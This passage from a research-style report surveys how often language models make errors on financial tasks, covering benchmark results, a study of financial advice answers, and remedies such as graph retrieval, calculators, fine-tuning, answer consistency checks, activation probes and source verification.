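| Gemini Flash | 3: 42.6%; 3.5: 57.9%; 3.6: 56.3%; 3.7: 59.0%; 3.8: 61.4% |
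| Grok | 4.3: 37.7%; 4.5: 48.4%; 4.6: 53.7%; 4.7: 52.3% |
| GPT Sol | 5.6: 53.8%; 6: 49.1%; 6.1: 52.0% |
| GPT Luna | 5.6: 55.0%; 6: 49.9% |

With 450 questions, the margin of error on a single score could be up to 4.6 points, so many of the small changes in score could be chance. The two drops from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 are about 5 points each. Either could be partly chance, but two similar drops make a real decline more likely. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model in the test, also scored slightly below all three GPT-5.6 models.

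OpenAI's latest release still trails the Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2. In the November results for version 2.1, which is part of Vals AI's *Vals Index*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 60.7%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 60.4%. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 58.9%, below GPT-6.1 Sol's 61.8%. The four Gemini 4 models scored between 65.1% and 68.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 69.5%.

The weakness seems specific to this kind of research. On another Vals AI test, which involves building financial models in Excel, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 76.0%, up from GPT-6 Astra's 72.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.4%, a lead of 1.4 points, compared with nearly 9 points on Finance Agent.

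These scores can't be converted directly into a rate of wrong figures, because an answer can lose marks for leaving out an insight that a skilled analyst would add, even if every number in it is right. The version 2 results by category show more clearly where models struggle. The best score was 81.8% for extracting and calculating reported figures, 60.5% for adjusted figures, and 34.5% for financial modelling, such as estimating a company's value from its expected cash flows. Perfect answers were rarer. The same Vals AI page gives both 50.88% and 55.79% as the share of the leading model's answers that were perfect.

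Progress has apparently stalled on a different reading task. Vals AI's *CorpFin* tested whether models understand long credit agreements, which set the terms of a loan. Vals AI retired it in August 2026 because scores had stopped rising, although the leader, Claude Opus 5, had reached only 73.2%. The next two models, from Anthropic and Moonshot AI, were within two points of it. Models from different companies may have stopped at about the same level because the remaining questions are very hard, or because some answers in the key are wrong or debatable, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

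### Size, release date and reasoning

A new flagship model is often larger than its predecessor, with more recent training data and more training in reasoning. Comparing models that differ in only one of these ways helps separate their effects on errors, but few such pairs exist.

#### Later training at the same size

*Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance*, from the industry research site AIMultiple, tested models on 238 hard questions from *FinanceReasoning*. The original Qwen3-235B scored 62.6%, and a later version, also with 235 billion parameters, scored 75.6%. The later version has "thinking" in its name, but the original was probably reasoning as well, because it wrote more text per question (about 5,000 tokens against 4,100). The 13-point gain therefore seems to come from better training, since neither size nor longer answers can explain it.

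#### Size

In three pairs of recent models, the smaller model scored within five points of the larger one, and in one pair it scored higher. Qwen3.8 Flash, the smaller model, got two fewer of AIMultiple's questions right than Qwen3.8 Max (87.4% against 88.2%). On Finance Agent version 2, GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.9%, two points above the full GLM 5.3, at about a tenth of the cost. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 4.5 points below the larger Claude Opus 5.5. But it scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so a few months of progress more than made up for its smaller size.

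The gap was much wider among older and smaller models. In *FAITH*, for example, Qwen3-8B restored 30.6% of the hidden numbers, while the leading models restored around 90%. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is far smaller than most of the "light" models of late 2026, so this result doesn't contradict the narrower gap among newer models.

Model size may also affect some steps more than others. In *BigFinanceBench* (2026), nine models calculated correctly in 84% to 88% of the records labelled "RD-clean", apparently those in which the model had already found the right data. They ranged from the compact Gemma 4 31B to Claude Opus 4.7. But Claude had 440 such records and Gemma had 186, which suggests that the larger model's advantage was in finding the data. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, had only 181. The similar calculation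 scores may also overstate the weaker models' ability, because the records in which they found the right data were probably the easier ones.

#### Reasoning

Training models to reason helps most with calculation and concepts. Allowing GPT-5.2 to reason raised its score on the spreadsheets in *FinSheet-Bench* from 57.7% to 80.4%.

Reasoning models seem to improve less on reading a document than on conceptual questions. In *FinanceQA* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 85.6% on conceptual questions, against 62.5% for GPT-4o, but 42.1% against 44.7% on basic questions about a document. The second gap is tiny. The published scores are consistent with a set of 38 basic questions, which would mean o1 got one fewer right. Both models scored 2.2% on questions that required assumptions about missing information. These are old models, and their successors may have improved on all three types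 of question.

Spörer argues that reasoning no longer predicts accuracy on Financial Touchstone, mainly because Mistral 3 came fifth and Magistral, the same company's reasoning model, came nineteenth. But the appendix shows that Spörer used the large version of Mistral 3 and the medium version of Magistral, so the models differ in size as well as reasoning. Spörer's other example, GLM 5 in fourth place, is weaker still, because the abstract calls it a non-reasoning model but the methods section lists it among the models that ran in reasoning mode.

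#### Release date

Newer models do not always make fewer errors on a particular task. GPT-5 and the older o3 both scored 81% on questions that Snorkel AI created from 10-Ks. Markelevich and colleagues found that a newer Gemini model made more mistakes than an older one in some areas when copying figures from filings. The sharpest reversal is in *FinVerBench*, where Claude Sonnet 4 accepted every error-free set of accounts, while its successors Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 accepted none.

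These reversals may reflect how models interpret instructions, such as the checklist in *FinVerBench*, more than their ability. A company that switches models in software that reads filings should therefore rerun its own tests, even if the new model ranks higher on public ones.

### When people ask for financial advice

The worst recent results come from a test of financial advice. Saturn, a British company, asked 18 models 121 questions on topics such as pensions, mortgages, student loans and inheritance tax, and repeated each question five times. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the 17 models still in service answered correctly 43% of the time on average. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best, at 61%.

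| | Average correct | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All questions | 43% | 61% |
| Easiest questions, no calculation | 54% | – |
| Hard questions, with interacting tax rules | 12% | 33% |

Paid models averaged 51% and free ones 37%. CNews' *ИИ врет вам всегда* ("AI always lies to you", 2026), a Russian report, also reports that newer models did noticeably better than older ones. The 99% error rate in its headline is for the worst models on the hard questions.

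Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Incomplete answers, including those missing a required figure, limit or deadline, made up 55.5% of failures. If these answers had passed, the average score would have been about 75%, assuming each failure had only one cause. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3% to 4% of all answers.

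An omission about a deadline or a tax limit can still be expensive, and some of the invented rules were serious errors. One model produced a false rule that graduates could stop repaying student loans if they moved abroad. A mistake by Claude Haiku 4.5 about pension tax could have cost a saver £17,500, according to CNews.

Saturn has a commercial interest in the results because it sells technology to more than 750 financial advice firms, which may lose business if people ask chatbots instead. Its chief executive also used the findings to call for quick regulation of AI advice. The results may still be right, but Saturn chose both the questions and what a complete answer had to contain.

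The test also measures something different from reading a company's report, so a model could copy every figure in a 10-K correctly and still fail most of Saturn's hard questions. The answer to the question about Marlow's sales is on the page, and a user can check it in a few seconds. Someone who asks how much to pay into a pension doesn't give the model a document that contains the answer. The model has to recall or look up the current tax rules, work out which ones apply to that person, and mention risks the person didn't ask about.

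## What lowers the error rate apart from a newer model?

XBRL input removed almost all scale errors in the study of 5,000 annual reports, and connecting Claude to Daloopa's database nearly tripled its exact-match score. For the many documents without tagged data, researchers have tried better search, calculators, extra training on financial text and several ways of checking answers. Some of these remedies introduced new errors.

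### Searching with a graph

Retrieval helps when it finds the right passage, as it did for Llama 2 on financial abbreviations, but it often misses that passage. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer traced 48.9% of the twenty models' 20,682 failures to retrieved passages that lacked some or all of the answer. Supplying ten passages instead of five, or re-ranking them, did not improve results enough to justify the extra computation.

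In an earlier study, which the University of St. Gallen reported in December 2025, Spörer, Michael Gaus and Siegfried Handschuh tried a method called GraphRAG. *From Local to Global* (2024) introduced it for questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are, which no single passage answers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts facts from the report, such as figures and business divisions, and records how they relate to each other.
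2. An algorithm sorts the resulting network, or graph, into groups of related facts.
3. The model writes summaries of each group at several levels of detail.
4. When a user asks a question, the system answers from the summaries instead of searching the raw text.

With GraphRAG, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but its hallucination rate rose by 6.1 points, or about three extra answers with invented content for each extra correct one. Handschuh suggests that the group summaries sometimes confuse the model. This is plausible because a model also wrote the summaries, and if a summary leaves out the year for a figure, the model answering the question can't recover the year.

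The university doesn't give the rates before the change. If they were Gemini's 91.6% accuracy and 3.2% hallucination rates from the first version of the test, the new rates would be 93.7% and 9.3%, which add up to 103%. Either the starting rates were different or some answers counted as correct even though they contained an unsupported claim.

Other results on graph systems conflict. *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) cites graph systems that reduced hallucinations on questions from FinanceBench. But Shukla, Prabhakar and colleagues, in *GraphRAG Analysis for Financial Narrative Summarization*, found that ordinary retrieval did better than graph retrieval at summarising long financial reports. *FinSage* (2025) also reports poor results from a graph on company filings, though that graph had categories only for organisations, people, places and events, not for financial figures.

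Barry, Caillaut and colleagues (2025) note in *GraphRAG* that performance depends on the documents, the graph's design and the task, which may explain the disagreement. A graph seems most useful for questions whose answers are spread across a report. It helps less when someone needs one figure from one table, and that figure may come from a faulty summary.

### Calculators

Before a bank lends to a company, an analyst often copies the company's accounts into a standard form, a job called spreading. *FinSpread-Bench* (Klees and Eber, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using 84 documents with 1,312 fields to fill in. One model read the figures from the documents, and a second used tools such as a calculator to decide which figure belonged in each field. The table shows results for the second model when Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reading.

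| Second model | Calculator | Fields matched |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 96.5% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 54.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 34.1% |
| People | – | about 89% |

Access to a calculator lowered GPT-5.2's error rate from 6.0% to 3.5%, a reduction of about 40%. That is roughly the same benefit as upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. The calculator helped most with accounts for part of a year, where the model may have to add up monthly figures without counting any month twice.

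Most of the remaining errors were in classifying numbers, for example deciding whether a loan was short-term or long-term debt. A calculator can't help with classification, and lenders have their own rules for it.

The low scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 come largely from unfinished forms, which made up 59.5% of Haiku's outputs and 38.1% of Sonnet's. On the forms they completed, they matched 84.3% and 88.2% of fields. Ordinary software can detect a missing field and prompt the model again, which might recover some of the loss, but probably not all of it, because the unfinished forms were mostly the hardest cases.

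The comparison with people is much weaker evidence than the comparison with and without a calculator. Klees and Eber work for Taktile, which sells software to lenders. They put human performance on these documents at "around 89%" but don't say how many people they tested, how experienced those people were, how long they had or who wrote the answer key.

These details matter because a field counts as correct only if it follows a particular lender's rules. Klees and Eber attribute some of the human errors to inconsistent use of ambiguous guidelines. If the model's instructions spelled out the intended reading and the people's guidelines did not, the people had a harder task. They also write that near-perfect results usually require repeated adjustments as unusual cases turn up. If Taktile made such adjustments using these 84 documents, the model's score is partly the result of tailoring the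 setup to them. A fairer test would give analysts and the model the same instructions and a new set of documents.

Calculators help weaker models more. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short financial calculations with every input supplied. Mistral-7B got 29 of 100 right and the newer Ministral 3 8B got 72, while GPT-5 got 49 of 50 right with minimal reasoning. In every wrong answer about a change, Ministral had dropped the minus sign. Ordinary Python code scored 100% because Python had also produced the answer key.

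*CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) describes a system that does all the arithmetic in prewritten code rather than in the model. The system answers questions about fixed deposits, which are savings left with a bank for a set term. The model identifies the amount, the term and how often the bank pays interest, and the code then finds the interest rate, counts the days and calculates the result.

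Parekh and colleagues' system, which calculates with code written in advance, got 95.54% of calculation questions right. It did better than GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the formulas and rates but no such code. The researchers conclude that a system's design matters more than the size of its model. However, the code also contained the bank's rules for things like leap years and early withdrawal, which the other models had to apply from written instructions, so the advantage may come as much from the coded rules as from exact arithmetic. The test had 126 questions about one product, and nobody could write code in advance for every measure that companies define for themselves.

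### Training on financial text

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can teach it the vocabulary and style of a field, but it can also do serious damage. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 2023. They trained one on about 1,000 examples of financial writing and the other on a mixture of those examples, 500 questions about finance, and 2,000 numeracy exercises, such as calculating ratios.

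All three versions then summarised 240 short texts, half of which contained no amounts of money or other absolute figures. Li and Liu counted the summaries that included a currency figure that was not in the source. The last two columns come from their detailed counts.

| Version | All texts | 160 artificial texts | 80 excerpts from 10-Ks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 5.4% | 0% | 19% |
| Financial writing | 82.5% | 79% | 90% |
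| Writing, questions and numeracy | 90.8% | 98% | 78% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version, but its results tables give 90.8%. Even the original model's 5.4% is probably too high, because nearly all of its flagged summaries had correctly repeated an amount from a 10-K that the detection program wrongly classified as invented.

Li and Liu attribute the errors to the trained models inserting memorised figures. One NVIDIA excerpt gave a 142% rise in data centre revenue but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The version trained on financial writing reported revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million, none of which was in the text. The trained models also repeated figures across summaries of unrelated texts. The version trained on financial writing put "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries, and the version with numeracy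 training put "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries.

According to Li and Liu, the models had learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, so they supplied those figures even when the source didn't. The numeracy exercises never showed them when to leave a number out, though they did improve arithmetic. A version trained only on the exercises came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 calculations, compared with none for the original. A calculator would improve arithmetic more, without encouraging the model to invent figures.

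The evidence that numeracy training made the model invent figures more often is less convincing. The rate rose only on the artificial texts and fell from 90% to 78% on the real 10-K excerpts. To rule out the effect of extra training data, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and it invented currency figures in 64.6% of summaries. But this version often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left less room for invented figures. Li and Liu write that this problem doesn't affect the 26-point gap between 64.6% and 90.8%, although the 64.6% comes from the version that repeated itself.

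The training examples may also have been too similar. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of summaries from the version trained on financial writing, so it was probably very common in the examples. A more varied set, including summaries with no amounts, might have prevented much of the damage.

A small model from 2023 may not represent current ones. Li and Liu accept that larger models might resist the effect better but might also invent figures that are harder to spot. The gap between Mistral-7B and Ministral in *FinVeriQA* suggests that small models have improved too. Many users no longer need a specialised model for this work. Spörer left finance-specific models out of Financial Touchstone because they no longer match large general ones.

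### Asking more than once

If a model gives different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. Some companies therefore ask repeatedly and trust only the answers that stay the same. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested this approach at the fund manager Vanguard with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They varied each of 800 questions from professional exams and FinQA, for example by rewording it, translating it or adding irrelevant text.

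Keeping only consistent answers cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% (2,014 of 23,170 results) to 5.8% (1,213 of 20,792). Answers counted as consistent if they scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter still let through 60% of the errors. On FinQA, the only one of the four sets based on company reports, it let through 83% (271 of 327).

Comparing two models' answers catches fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent, because the models often make the same mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude shared 159 consistent errors, compared with about 45 expected by chance. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, since two good models will both consistently give a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

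Training models to reason may make self-consistency less useful. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using tests that were not specific to finance. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

### Predicting errors from a model's internal activity

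Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, looks for signs of error inside the model. As a model writes, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, which changes from one layer of the model to the next. Wang takes the lists from a layer two-thirds of the way through and averages them over the whole answer. A simple formula called a probe gives each number in the average a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

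score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the averaged list, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Wang set the weights using answers already marked right or wrong, so that a low score means the answer is probably wrong.

The test covered three small open-weight models and about 6,100 questions from FinQA. Wang called an answer confident if the model gave it in all eight repeat attempts. Wang scored each method by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

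| Model | Confident answers that were wrong | Probe | Best other signal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 0.766 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0.701 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 0.755 | 0.624 |

The other signals were the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words and its reply when asked whether its answer was true. The probe clearly outperformed both, but 0.5 is too low a baseline for it, because a probe that Wang trained on a model with random, untrained parameters still scored about 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text.

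A probe that used the model's activity from before the first word of its answer scored 0.70 to 0.73 on the same confident answers. The method therefore seems to work partly by detecting difficult questions, as well as mistakes in the answers.

Wang suggests using the scores to decide which answers people should check. Qwen3-8B got about 300 of every 1,000 questions wrong. If reviewers checked the 200 answers with the lowest scores, they would find about 135 of the errors (45%), compared with 60 if they picked 200 answers at random. Correcting the 135 errors would reduce the error rate from 30% to about 17%.

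The probe's lead was largest for sign errors and wrong calculations, but it had no consistent advantage on scale errors. Wang's grading also accepted answers that were wrong by a factor of 1,000, so "$150,000" would have matched $150 million. Counting those answers as errors didn't remove the probe's lead, but a company worried about scale errors would need to train a probe with stricter grading.

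The method also works poorly on new data. When a probe was trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, another set of questions about annual reports, or vice versa, it scored 0.07 to 0.16 lower than one trained on the same set it was tested on, and was usually worse than the simpler signals. A company would therefore need marked answers to its own kinds of questions to train a probe. It would also need access to the model's internal activity, which ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have. Wang tested only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, with Qwen's reasoning mode off, so it is unclear how well probes would work on leading models.

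### Checking answers against the source

The simplest rule-based check is whether the figure in an answer appears in the source. Rajpurohit and colleagues tested how well this works when the source is wrong. They took 60 passages from company filings and raised or lowered the relevant figure by 18% or 27%. Mistral-7B then answered a question about each passage five times. The five answers agreed about as often as with the original figures (59% against 55%), although accuracy fell from 50% to zero.

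| Check | Mistral-7B errors caught | DeepSeek-R1-8B errors caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Figure appears in the altered passage | 35% | 68% |
| Figure appears in the original passage | 77% | 90% |

The first check missed most of Mistral's errors because the false figure was in the passage. The second did much better, but that result is a best case because the check used the same passage the researchers had altered. In practice, a company could compare answers with the XBRL data in the original filing. This would reveal errors from a bad scan or a faulty copy, but not errors in the filing itself.

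Half of Mistral's answers on the unaltered passages were wrong, and the paper's figures imply that neither check caught any of them. Rajpurohit and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of extracting figures from raw tables. A real figure from the wrong row or year passes both checks because it does appear in the source. Catching such errors requires checking what the figure means. Rajpurohit and colleagues describe a system called VeriFin that does this by working out which calculation a claim requires, without looking at the model's answer, and taking the inputs from XBRL.

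A system that checks only the numbers can still give figures for the wrong company, as Rajpurohit and colleagues' own system did. On November 6, 2026, they asked it how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. It replied that revenue was $7.10 billion, up 7.6%, and didn't mention margins. Python had calculated the growth correctly, and a program had confirmed that every number matched the system's notes, but the notes contained sample figures for AMD, a rival chipmaker. Rajpurohit and colleagues now propose comparing the company attached to each figure with the company in the question, which would have caught the mistake.
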